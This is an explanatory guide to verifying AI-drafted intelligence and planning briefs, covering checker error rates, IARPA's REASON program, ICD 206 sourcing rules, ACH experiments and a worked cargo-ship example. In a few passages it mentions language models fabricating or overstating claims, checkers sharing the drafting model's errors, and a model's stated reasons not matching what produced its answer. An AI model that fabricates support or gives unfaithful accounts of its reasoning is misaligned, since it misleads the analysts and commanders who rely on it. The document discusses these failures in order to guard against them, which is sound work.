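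*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work in which a model's internal signals indicated whether it was correct even when its wording was overconfident. Similarly, Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than its readers could. The closest available guide to how well probes work is Yona and colleagues' figure of 70 to 85 percent for confidence signals in general. That figure uses the same ranking measure as BEACON, but the models answered from memory.

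Some probes learn to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. Kossen and others proposed this in 2024 to avoid repeated sampling. But if the model makes the same error every time, the semantic entropy is zero, so the probe learns to give that error a low score.

Even a probe trained on correctness does not measure whether a claim is supported. A model might correctly recall from its training that a certain type of bridge carries tanks, then cite the patrol's message, which doesn't say so. The probe would show little sign of error because the claim is true. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internal activations. A staff can get these from a model whose weights it has downloaded, but companies that sell answers over a network seldom provide them.

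### Why a conclusion is harder to check than a fact

Suppose a brief says that eleven loaded trucks crossed a bridge, that a loaded truck weighs about 20 tons, and that tanks can therefore very likely cross. The patrol's message supports the first statement and a vehicle manual supports the second. A checker could mark the first two statements as supported and give the paragraph a good score, even though the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

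The philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised a way of dividing up arguments that shows where this one fails. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, used his scheme to build a program in which people and language models edit an argument together. Applied to the bridge, the parts are:

| Part of the argument | Bridge example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Tanks can cross. |
| Grounds (the evidence) | Eleven loaded trucks crossed. |
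| Warrant (the rule that makes the evidence relevant) | A bridge that carries loaded trucks will carry tanks. |
| Backing (support for the rule) | None given |
| Qualifier (the strength of the claim) | "Very likely" |
| Rebuttal (when the claim would fail) | A tank weighs more than the bridge can hold. |

A conclusion can be unsupported even when the evidence is sound, because the warrant, the assumption that links the evidence to the conclusion, is wrong. Writers often leave the warrant out, so a program that checks only the sentences in the draft can't test it. Once somebody writes it down, an engineer or an entailment check with the right manual can reject it quickly.

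Entailment is also the wrong standard for most judgments. Even an engineers' rating of 80 tons doesn't guarantee that tanks can cross, since a flood might have damaged the bridge overnight. A strict checker would label the conclusion "not established" whether it rested on the rating or on the trucks. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* found that this kind of excessive caution caused 41.4 percent of errors on a set of scientific claims, because checkers tended to reject a claim unless the source stated every part of it. A looser standard would accept more good judgments, but also more bad ones.

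GroundWork keeps a fixed record of what the source documents contain, separate from the argument the user is building. The language model can propose evidence or a warrant, but the proposal enters the argument only when a person accepts it. Vink and colleagues tried the program with four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology. The experts distinguished the role evidence played in an argument from the weight it deserved, which depended on its authority, credibility, age and context. A study of four people can reveal problems with a design, but it can't establish whether the program helps users catch more bad inferences.

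### A worked example with 40 claims

Imagine a draft with 40 claims, each of which has a 5 percent chance of being unsupported. A checker has a miss rate of 20 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. On average, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Supported claims | 3.8 | 34.2 | 38 |
| Total | 5.4 | 34.6 | 40 |

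A reviewer would get between five and six flags per draft, and only about 30 percent of them would be correct. Checking those flags is still much less work than checking all 40 claims. But a reviewer who finds that most flags are false may start to dismiss them, including some that are correct.

The chance that any given claim is unsupported and also gets past the checker is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that at least one unsupported claim passes is

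1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

About one draft in three would still contain an unsupported claim after the software check, even if the reviewer handled every flag correctly. Without the check, 87 percent of drafts would contain one.

These error rates correspond to a balanced accuracy of 85 percent, which is better than any system achieved on LLM-AggreFact's CNN summaries. If the checker instead missed 37 percent of unsupported claims, its balanced accuracy would match the best score there, and at least one unsupported claim would pass in 53 percent of drafts. On plain accuracy, the checker in the example would score 89.5 percent, lower than the 95 percent scored by a program that passed every claim and caught no errors.

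The number of flags is also a misleading measure of how many claims are unsupported. The checker flags 13.5 percent of claims in a draft where only 5 percent are unsupported. An auditor who knows the checker's error rates can correct for this:

(0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.05

The numerator is the share of claims flagged minus the false alarm rate, and the denominator is 1 minus both error rates. The correction needs hundreds of claims to be reliable, and the error rates must come from similar documents. Vectara also uses a checking model for its leaderboard, so its hallucination rates probably include some false alarms and miss some real errors.

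### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

A second checker would improve these figures only if it didn't make exactly the same mistakes as the first. If the two had the same error rates but made their errors independently, both would miss an unsupported claim only 4 percent of the time, and the share of drafts with an undetected unsupported claim would fall from 33 to 8 percent. Reviewers would have more work, since a flag from either checker would count, and the average draft would have about nine flags.

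The same problem can arise between the writer and the checker. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that a model used as a judge has its own tendency to hallucinate. If the drafting model treats a truck sighting as evidence about tanks, a checker built on the same model may do the same. In the 40-claim example, if shared habits raised the miss rate to 60 percent, at least one unsupported claim would pass in 70 percent of drafts.

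How likely a checking model is to miss a writing model's error depends on where the error came from. In Zyskind's experiments, models rejected most of their own overstatements when asked to check them separately, so checking with a fresh prompt can catch errors caused by the original question. It is less likely to help with gaps in the model's knowledge. A model from another company might fill some of those gaps, but companies train on much of the same public text. An engineers' load table or a program that calculates movement times is a better second check, because it does not depend on what any language model has learned.

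### Sources the checker cannot see

A checker can only compare a claim with documents it can open. This limit is manageable in the courts, where most judgments are public and anyone can look up a citation. Even so, *GauntletScore* reports that a database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content, from more than 40 countries, by November 2026.

Intelligence reports often cite material that only a few people may read. If a checker runs on a network that does not hold a cited intercept, it should report that it could not check the claim. Labeling the claim "not established" would suggest that the software had read the source and found that it did not support the claim. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* helps distinguish these cases by using separate labels for unverifiable, irrelevant and false claims,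 though only claims labeled "supported" pass in its method.

In the Chinese ship case, a checker would have needed the manifest to test whether the cargo was identified correctly. At Minab, checking against the cited database would not have exposed the error, because the database was out of date, though an independent list of schools might have.

A checker that reads only the passages a draft cites may also miss contrary evidence in documents it can open. One report may fully support a claim that three others contradict. Finding the other three requires a new search of the whole collection, and such searches were one of the main aims of a US intelligence program.

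### REASON, a checker for intelligence drafts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals in March 2023 for its Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON) program. According to IARPA's *REASON* page, the software would work like a grammar checker but comment on evidence and reasoning. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gave Curveball as an example of the failures the program was meant to prevent.

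The program's solicitation, which HSToday published, required software that could find additional evidence for and against a draft's judgments, identify strengths and weaknesses in its reasoning, and turn the results into comments that an analyst could use. The solicitation defined weak reasoning as reasoning that fails to substantiate a judgment or contains a logical flaw, which is very close to the definition of an unsupported conclusion.

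Steven Rieber, the program's manager, had worked on analytic standards at ODNI. In DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*, he said that analysts seldom had time for the structured methods they learned in training. He also said the task was harder than checking grammar because real-life reasoning about complex issues has no formal rules like those of grammar.

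IARPA's *REASONBAA Amendment2 QandA*, a list of answers to potential bidders, describes how the agency planned to test the software. Each round would have about 25 problems. For the evidence task, a system would search a collection that included at least 25 years of articles from at least 20 major news outlets, and return up to eight items that the draft had not cited. Evaluators would score the items for relevance and give less credit for repetition. They would also test the systems on classified documents, which the developers would not see.

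Each of the program's two phases would end with an exam in which people write reports individually, apparently with a control group. Raters would score the reports on six standards from the intelligence agencies' analytic directive: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. IARPA told bidders that a report can be well written or persuasive without being well reasoned. Of the tests and trials described so far, this exam comes closest to measuring whether an AI tool helps people write better-supported intelligence reports.

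However, the evidence task gave systems no credit for pointing out missing evidence, which was a gap in the design. One bidder offered software that would also do this, for example by identifying a fact that would greatly strengthen a claim if found. IARPA replied that systems could cite only items in the collection, so reporting that nobody had looked at the north bank of the river would not have counted.

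REASON also could have helped with Curveball only if the documents it could search included doubts about him. It might have been more useful for the aluminum tubes, where a comment on the draft's reasoning could have prompted analysts to explain why they had set aside the tubes' match with Iraq's rockets.

IARPA planned a first phase of 24 months and a second of 18, and warned at the start that success was not guaranteed. Proposals were due in May 2023, so the first phase should have finished by now if the program went ahead on schedule. IARPA's page lists no research teams or results, and none appear to be public.

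### Checklists and the CIA's AI coworkers

Other projects give a model a checklist. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, used 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners to draw up criteria for reports on cyberattacks, then had a language model apply them. The model's scores were closer to those of experienced practitioners than the scores from two existing methods were, and its comments were more specific.

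Some of the criteria concern support, such as whether a report's factual descriptions are accurate and state their assumptions. Another criterion is whether the conclusion is clear and persuasive. That is reasonable for a report that managers need to act on quickly, but if a checklist adds these scores together, good writing could make up for a weak inference. A headquarters would do better to score support separately.

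The intelligence agencies' own standards can also serve as a checklist. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) proposed rating AI systems from 0 to 3 on each of the nine standards. A system would score well on separating information from judgments, for example, if its summaries linked to the reports behind them. The scorecard rates whole systems, so a high score would not show that any particular claim was sound, and the paper's three examples were only illustrations. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing asks researchers how anyone could verify that a model meets the standards.

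The CIA still plans to use AI to check analysts' drafts. In April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said analysts would get AI "coworkers" in the coming years to help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis also said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time the previous year. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. A little over three years earlier, Rieber had told DefenseScoop that fully automated reports would need to be "just about perfect", because the agencies could not risk a mistake.

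When software compares a draft with the standards, it can easily find a likelihood term that is not on the approved list, or a confidence level in the same sentence as a likelihood. It can check with moderate reliability whether a cited passage states the fact it is cited for. Judging whether the evidence justifies "very likely" is the hardest task, and the published tests give little reason to trust software to do it.

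Key judgments are the main conclusions of an intelligence report, so a tool that drafts them does part of the analysts' thinking, although Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". If the same tool then compares the draft with the standards, it is likely to miss the kinds of errors it makes when drafting. The CIA could measure this by planting unsupported judgments, some written by the tool and some by people, in old reports and comparing how many of each the tool flags.

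## Checking a draft by hand before release

A person still has to judge whether the evidence justifies a conclusion, and can use a fixed list of checks to know what to look for.

### Eight checks in order

These checks combine requirements from the US analytic standards with precautions based on the failures described so far. No published experiment has tested them together.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
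|---|---|---|
| 1. Mark every sentence as information, assumption or judgment | Judgments written as facts | Assumptions nobody wrote down |
| 2. Open the original source for each piece of information | Invented facts, changed details, lost caveats | Sources that are themselves wrong |
| 3. Confirm that the sources are independent and current | One informant counted twice, outdated entries | A shared origin that no document mentions |
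| 4. Ask whether each judgment follows at the strength stated | Overbroad conclusions, unwritten assumptions | Errors that only a specialist would notice |
| 5. Look for contrary evidence and a rival explanation | Conclusions that fit only the selected evidence | Evidence nobody has collected |
| 6. Restate likelihood and confidence | Vague or inflated wording | An approved term attached to a weak judgment |
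| 7. Record what the AI did | Questions that assumed their answer | AI use that the drafter forgot or hid |
| 8. Have someone outside the drafting approve release | Gaps the drafters no longer notice | Errors that seem plausible to everyone |

The reviewer first marks each sentence as information, assumption or judgment, because each kind needs a different check. Information can be compared with one source, but a judgment has to be weighed against all the evidence. An assumption needs either evidence or a plain statement that the writer is assuming it. Checking sources before reasoning saves effort, because a judgment often fails when a fact it depends on is wrong.

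The drafter should save prompts and answers while working, even though the reviewer looks at them late in the check. Without this record, an organization can misreport where a claim came from, as West Midlands Police did.

### An invented report on a cargo ship

Suppose an analyst gives a language model five documents about a freighter and asks, "What weapons is the *Orla Dane* carrying?" The documents are the ship's manifest, an informant's report, a local news article, a sanctions notice and a log of ship-tracking signals. The model writes:

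> The freighter *Orla Dane* left Port Kessim on May 3 with 40 crates of guidance components. Two sources confirm that the crates came from a missile factory. The ship's owner is a front company for the Tarvian navy. The ship switched off its tracking signal on May 6 to hide its route. We have high confidence that it is very likely carrying missile parts to rebels in Dorrin.

Every sentence fails at least one check.

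| Draft sentence | Failed check | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| "40 crates of guidance components" | Opening the original source | The manifest lists "electronic navigation equipment", which civilian ships also use. |
| "Two sources confirm" | Independence | The informant is a crane operator who also spoke to a reporter. The article quotes a crane operator. |
| "front company for the Tarvian navy" | Currency | The sanctions notice dates from 2021. The company sold the ship in 2024. |
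| "switched off its tracking signal to hide its route" | Marking, then rival explanation | Only the loss of signal is information. Receivers lost 11 other ships nearby at the same time, which suggests a reception fault. |
| "high confidence that it is very likely carrying missile parts to rebels" | Strength, then likelihood and confidence | Little of the supporting evidence remains, and no document names a recipient. The sentence also combines a confidence level with a likelihood. |

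While looking for contrary evidence, the reviewer learns that port inspectors opened 200 similar shipments and found weapons parts in 10. That gives a starting probability of 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the crane operator is six times as likely to tell his story if the crates held missile parts as he is if they didn't. The odds become 6 to 19, a probability of 24 percent, which is "unlikely" on the intelligence agencies' scale.

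If the reviewer had counted the news article as a second witness, the odds would have risen to 36 to 19, or 65 percent. If the navy connection and the lost signal had each doubled the odds again, the result would have been 144 to 19, or 88 percent, which matches the draft's term "very likely". So the draft's conclusion could have come from counting one man's account twice and accepting two claims that fail on inspection.

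The factor of six is a guess, but any factor from about 5 to 15 gives a result in the "unlikely" range.

The record of AI use then shows that the analyst's question assumed there were weapons aboard. Finally, an officer who took no part in the drafting asks how the inspectors chose which shipments to open. They had mostly picked suspicious ones, so 5 percent is probably too high for an ordinary shipment. The reviewer releases this version:

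> The freighter *Orla Dane* left Port Kessim on May 3 with 40 crates that its manifest lists as electronic navigation equipment. A crane operator said the crates came from a missile factory, but he was repeating what a truck driver had told him. A news article with the same account probably relies on the same man. The ship is unlikely to be carrying missile parts. Port inspectors found such parts in 10 of 200 similar shipments, most of which they had already suspected. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has opened the crates and we do not know how the driver learned where they came from. A photograph of the crate labels or the name of the buyer could change this assessment. A language model wrote the first draft, and an analyst checked each statement against its source.

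The new version leaves out the former owner and the lost signal because neither is now evidence about the cargo. If other headquarters have already received those claims, the reviewer should correct them explicitly. A commander who read the first version might have prepared a boarding party, while the new version gives a reason to get a photograph first.

### How a source reference lets a reader trace a claim

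The reviewer could check the manifest only because the draft cited it as the source of the claim. US rules for such citations are in ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The current version dates from January 2015.

Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or part of the analysis depends on one. That includes judgments, alternative views and confidence levels as well as facts. The endnote identifies who produced the source, its title and date, the page where there is one, and an identifier that lets a reader find it without confusion. It also carries classification markings. Leaving those out, the endnote for the manifest might be:

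> Port Kessim customs office, manifest K-0417, "Cargo of the *Orla Dane*", May 3, page 2. The shipper described the contents; customs officers did not open the crates.

The second sentence of that endnote is a source descriptor, a short account of what makes the source more or less believable. Analysts should preferably put descriptors in the main text, where more people will read them. For intelligence and diplomatic reports, they must take the descriptor from the source and explain any substantial change. A drafting model that shortened "repeating what a truck driver told him" to "port worker with direct access" would break this rule.

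Endnotes should cite the most original source available in usable form. If the *Orla Dane* report cited last week's intelligence summary instead of the manifest, a reader would find the phrase "guidance components" in both the report and the summary and think the claim was sound. The text must explain why a source is relevant unless that would be obvious to anyone who opens it. Such explanations would help readers check conclusions that no single document contains, such as a forecast of unit readiness drawn from supply and maintenance records.

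ODNI keeps background reading separate from evidence. Analysts may list further sources that give context, but only after the endnotes and with a reason for each. They may not add such sources just to show how widely they searched. This restriction is useful because a language model can produce a long reading list in seconds. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most, and where they agree or conflict. For the *Orla Dane*, that summary would have to include the fact that the missile story came from one man.

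When a source may disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. The directive's examples include web posts, phone conversations and transcripts of chat sessions. It was written in 2015 with conversations between people in mind, but the same rule could sensibly apply to an exchange with a chatbot.

A chatbot's answer is still a poor substitute for its source document. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation and Writing Guidance for Generative AI Use in Academic Work* tells students to verify AI output against credible sources and cite them. For the cargo claim, an analyst should cite the manifest as evidence and mention the chatbot separately as part of the method. A newer intelligence standard, signed in December 2024, covers how to cite AI-generated reporting and services, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research explains that the citation details matter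 because a different model version, prompt or setting can produce a different answer.

ICD 206 originally applied only to the product types each agency had listed. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) extended proper sourcing to all analytic products. Neither directive covers an engineer's running estimate or a planning brief, though a headquarters could use their format for both.

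A correct endnote shows the reviewer only where to look. ICD 206 does not require the analyst to quote the relevant passage, but doing so would save the reviewer a search.

### Experiments on structured methods

Intelligence agencies teach methods for weighing rival explanations. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed to counter confirmation bias. An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses and adds up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

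*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows how analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) can go wrong by ignoring supporting evidence. Suppose five pieces of evidence are rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one hypothesis, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another. ACH favors the second, which has almost no support, because its negative ratings total −1 instead of −2. Ignoring support makes sense for a claim such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. Few intelligence questions can be settled that way, since one contrary report seldom proves, for example, that a ship is not carrying weapons.

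Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organization. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training and then used the method, while the others worked however they liked. Everyone judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him, such as his age and languages. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' theorem, which combines the tribes' sizes with the evidence. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work from the same experiment.

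| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 12% | 52% |
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Tested whether a changed assumption would alter the conclusion | 60% | 4% |

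The small differences in the first three rows could be due to chance. Both groups did only slightly better than random guessing, which would have produced an average error of 33 points. The effect on the use of tribe sizes was much clearer. ACH has no step for including such starting probabilities, but they can change the result substantially. In the *Orla Dane* example, a reviewer who ignored the inspection record and started at even odds would have put the chance of missile parts at 86 percent instead of 24 percent.

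ACH made analysts more thorough. They also rated the usefulness of the evidence far more accurately, with an average correlation of 0.68 between their ratings and a mathematical measure, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But their probability estimates were no more accurate.

The experiment may not be a fair test of ACH, because few of the analysts used it properly. Only 5 of the 25 followed its central rule of counting just the contrary evidence, and 9 reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. The analysts were also fairly new, with an average of 14 months' experience. The experiment is therefore better evidence about teaching ACH in half a day than about how well the method works when experts use it. However, Dhami and colleagues cite earlier work in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions, and a method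 that people don't follow is of little use to a headquarters.

The task also supplied all four hypotheses, so the experiment could not test whether ACH helps an analyst think of an explanation that nobody has mentioned, such as a reception fault. That might be the main benefit of ACH in real work. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems, with ambiguous and deceptive evidence, should be harder for ACH than this one.

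Other tests have also found limited benefits. In a small study by Lehner and others, ACH reduced confirmation bias among people without analytic experience but not among those who had it. In 2020, Maegherman and others gave 191 law students a case against a suspect. Students trained in ACH looked mainly for evidence that could clear him, but so did students who had only read about bias, and the two groups gave similar ratings of his guilt.

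A reviewer can keep the useful parts of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) without its scoring rule. The reviewer writes down at least one rival to the draft's explanation, asks how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between them, and checks how the conclusion would change if an assumption were wrong. The reviewer should then weigh the supporting and contrary evidence together, along with any known starting probability.

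### One reviewer or several

*Better Together* tested whether people can apply the US analytic standards consistently. Fifteen trained raters used criteria from the standards to score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual ratings had poor reliability, so a report's score depended heavily on who rated it. Scores averaged across several raters had good to excellent reliability. The paper recommends at least three raters for real products, which are harder to judge.

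A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If one rater's scores have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters' scores has a reliability of

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.4, three raters have a combined reliability of 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67. The formula assumes they judge separately. If three officers discuss a draft before scoring it, their scores may agree more but provide less independent information.

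Reviewers' judgments can be reliable without being accurate. For example, three reviewers could all accept "guidance components" because none of them opened the manifest. A headquarters with three reviewers might do better to have one trace the sources, one argue for a rival explanation and one judge the main conclusion than to have all three read the whole draft. *Better Together* did not test that arrangement.

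Getting people to follow any fixed sequence may be difficult. *Development and Content Validation of the Analysis Support Guide* (Dhami and Careless, 2021) notes earlier findings that analysts do not routinely work through their tasks in a logical order. A former practitioner wrote in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of thousands of assessments used the official framework for likelihood. Release software that requires a completed checklist might help, though people can still tick boxes without looking.

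### Proposals for AI-assisted drafts

McMahon, a senior US intelligence analyst, argued in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) for revising the US analytic standards because they did not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. McMahon also worked out what an AI tool would have to do for its users to meet the two of the nine standards that cover separating facts from judgments and considering alternatives.

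The tool would need to cite its sources, put their exact words in quotation marks, and describe events without adding meaning to them. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through stop lights and go the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" gives a judgment instead of the observations. It should list what the team saw, then say that this may indicate an attempt to avoid surveillance and cite a source on how people do that. The reader can then consider other explanations, such as a drunk or lost driver. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving, the tool should revise its conclusion.

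The tool should also explain why it rated an alternative less persuasive. The reviewer also needs to check this explanation, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

McMahon proposed adding a paragraph to the standards that would require analysts who use generative AI to "rely on their own, independent judgment". They would have to be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The rule would cover judgments but not every search or sorting tool, because analysts often can't know where AI has processed the data they receive.

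An approving officer could ask the analyst to explain the conclusion without the draft. This would expose an analyst who hadn't read the sources, but it wouldn't prove that the judgment was independent, because a person can learn a model's argument and repeat it sincerely. A provisional judgment that the analyst wrote down before opening the model's draft would be better evidence of independence.

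McMahon also wanted a standing group to study how AI affects the standards, and a pre-mortem, an exercise in which people imagine a failure before it happens. One committee would invent scenarios in which analysts use an AI tool during a crisis, and another would work out how the tool could contribute to an intelligence failure. The Chinese ship case would now make a good scenario.

ODNI's policy *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes intelligence personnel accountable for analysis derived from AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings.

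A 2026 proposal from within the US intelligence profession has five parts, and the evidence for them varies.

| Proposal | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Separate AI contributions from human ones, and describe the prompts | Prompts can reveal a loaded question. Labels alone may make readers distrust sound claims. |
| Require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured methods | Rival explanations are worth seeking, but tests of ACH found little gain in accuracy. |
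| Use several AI models together with human judgment | This helps only where the models make different mistakes. |
| Train analysts in AI's limitations | Subject knowledge probably helps. A short introduction to AI could increase overreliance. |
| Keep audit logs, add validation steps and review failures afterwards | No trial has measured the benefit, but the logs would help investigators find where an error began. |

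With audit logs, agencies could also identify which reports were written with the help of AI and draw the random sample they need to measure a failure rate.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief recommends expanding the standards to cover the data given to an AI tool, its prompts and the reasons for choosing a particular model. It also argues that AI can now test rival hypotheses at a scale that used to take too much labor. A model can search thousands of documents for contrary reports, which would help with the fifth check, but the analyst still has to read the reports it finds. The article warns that polished graphics can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports, so a reviewer should check maps and charts as well as the text.

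### Checking forecasts and plans

Tracing a claim to its source works best when the claim concerns the present or the past. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that checks on data sources and a model's past performance help least when AI predicts an enemy's actions or recommends a plan. Nobody can know beforehand whether such output is right, and people may still disagree afterwards, because a plan can fail despite being the best one available, or succeed by coincidence.

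Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help find, such as what is inside the *Orla Dane*'s crates. A mystery has no objectively correct solution, such as how best to respond to an enemy who has not yet decided what to do. Pfaff proposes judging how well the staff and its AI tools, taken together, fit the situation they face. This has three parts:

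- **Representation:** whether the system detects the relevant information and presents it accurately and clearly, without costing too much time or effort.
- **Inference:** whether its explanations are plausible, coherent and suited to the circumstances, or depend on accidental patterns in old data.
- **Adaptation:** whether its output supports timely decisions, and whether the staff and tools change their view when events prove them wrong.

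Suppose a model predicts that an enemy brigade will withdraw across a river within three days. To check representation, the reviewer asks whether the map shows the enemy's bridging units and marks unobserved areas. To check inference, the reviewer asks why withdrawal explains the observed truck movements better than resupply does. For adaptation, the staff names signs that would change the forecast, such as artillery moving forward, and assigns someone to watch for them. US analytic standards already call for such indicators.

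Pfaff's approach doesn't set a score at which a forecast is good enough to act on. It also relies on repeated cycles of prediction and feedback, which suit a long campaign better than a single decision to board a ship. Commanders could mistake fast adaptation for good judgment if a staff kept changing a forecast without making it more accurate.

Reviewers can also use source tracing to check the present facts behind a forecast. The prediction about the brigade, for example, depends on where its trucks are and which bridges still stand. If one of these facts is false, that may be enough to reject the forecast. The only part reviewers can't check this way is the step from those facts to the enemy's future behavior.

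Arithmetic can expose some errors in that step. Suppose an analyst gives the brigade a 60 percent chance of holding its position, 40 percent of withdrawing and 20 percent of attacking. If exactly one of these must happen, the total should be 100 percent, not 120. Subtracting a third of the excess from each figure gives about 53, 33 and 13 percent. The chance of holding then falls from "likely" to "roughly even chance".

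Mandel and colleagues applied this kind of correction to the British analysts' estimates and cut their average error by 35 percent. Averaging all 50 corrected sets of estimates brought the total reduction to 61 percent, and groups of two or three were enough for most of the gain from averaging. The tribe problem was not a forecast, but a staff can use the correction on forecasts because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The gain from averaging should be treated with some caution, because averaging reduced the error of randomly generated numbers by a similar amount, mainly by removing extremes. However, averaging improved the ranking of the four tribes only when the numbers came from analysts.

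Over a longer period, a headquarters can keep a record of its forecasts to see how well calibrated they are. If only 50 of every 100 events given a 70 percent chance happen, readers should trust the next 70 percent forecast less, especially on a similar subject. This requires forecasts with a clear outcome and date, because a statement such as "The enemy may seek to regain the initiative" can never count as wrong.

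For a plan, the reviewer can check the inputs, the calculations and whether the commander has made the necessary choices. A movement plan should show distances and speeds, and a plan to defend two ports should state which one it leaves exposed if there are too few interceptors for both. The reviewer can also ask what the earliest sign of failure would be and what the force would do then. A good answer doesn't guarantee success, but a staff that has no answer may not understand its own plan.

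### What to keep when time is short

No published study has timed the full sequence, but a rough example gives a sense of the time involved. A brief might contain 25 factual claims and three main judgments. If opening and reading each source takes three minutes, checking the claims takes 75 minutes. Testing each judgment for 15 minutes adds 45 minutes, and the wording, the AI record and final approval might take another 30. The total is two and a half hours, which is too long if, for example, a ship will leave the area in 20 minutes.

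The reviewer should then start from the decision and look for the claim that, if wrong, would change it. For the *Orla Dane*, that claim is about the cargo. A mistake in the sailing date may not matter, but there is no reason to board the ship if the crates contain ordinary navigation equipment.

| Time available | What to check |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Open the original source for the claim on which the decision depends. Check its date. Mark everything else as unchecked. |
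| 30 minutes | Also find out whether the supporting sources share an origin, look for one innocent explanation, and ask a colleague who did not draft the report to read the main judgment. |
| Several hours | Complete all eight checks. |

Restating the likelihood takes seconds, so even the shortest review should include it. Software can save the prompts automatically. Reviewers can add detailed endnotes, list all the alternatives and label minor sentences later.

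ICD 206 lets an agency release an urgent report without full sourcing, but the agency must reissue it with the sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The agency can delay writing the references, but it still needs the evidence when it first releases the report. The reissue also does little for a commander who acts on the first version within the hour.

If the reviewer can't open the crucial source in time, they should mark the claim as unverified and name the office that holds the document. A note such as "Unverified: Port Kessim holds the manifest, and nobody here has read it" takes a few seconds to write and lets the commander have someone telephone the port before the boarding party leaves.

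## Official rules and how far they are followed

Few of these checks are required for everyone who drafts with a language model. Intelligence analysts must follow the directives ICD 203 on analysis and ICD 206 on sourcing, whatever tool they use. Planners and engineers who write briefs with a language model are subject to separate Pentagon and service rules, most of which deal with buying and fielding AI systems.

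### Who must verify, disclose and answer for a draft

The U.S. Army (2024) gives ordinary users the plainest instruction in a June 2024 memo. They "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use" and should label any document that a generative AI tool helped to write. They are not automatically responsible for what the tool produces, but they are responsible for the products and decisions they make with its help. For example, if a chatbot produces a false claim that tanks can cross a bridge, the captain using it isn't at fault for the error but is responsible for the claim after putting it in a brief.

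In official instructions, "should" normally marks a recommendation and "must" an obligation. The memo therefore makes users responsible for the result but only recommends the two steps most likely to prevent a bad result. In *Generative AI at the DoW*, the law firm Tully Rinckey takes a similar view of responsibility under military law, treating AI as a tool and the service member as still its operator.

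A second memo, which the U.S. Army (2025) issued in August 2025, requires the people who run an AI system to decide which prompts and answers count as official records, based on their content, context and purpose, and to write down their reasons. ExecutiveGov described the memo as requiring them to keep all user interactions as official records, which goes further than the Army's wording. An exchange about a ship's cargo would almost certainly count as an official record. Because the people who run the system are responsible for these records, an investigator would not have to depend on the analyst's memory, as Parliament had to depend on a chief constable's in the Birmingham case. Personnel must also disclose such records in response to Freedom of Information Act requests, although the act lets agencies withhold classified material.

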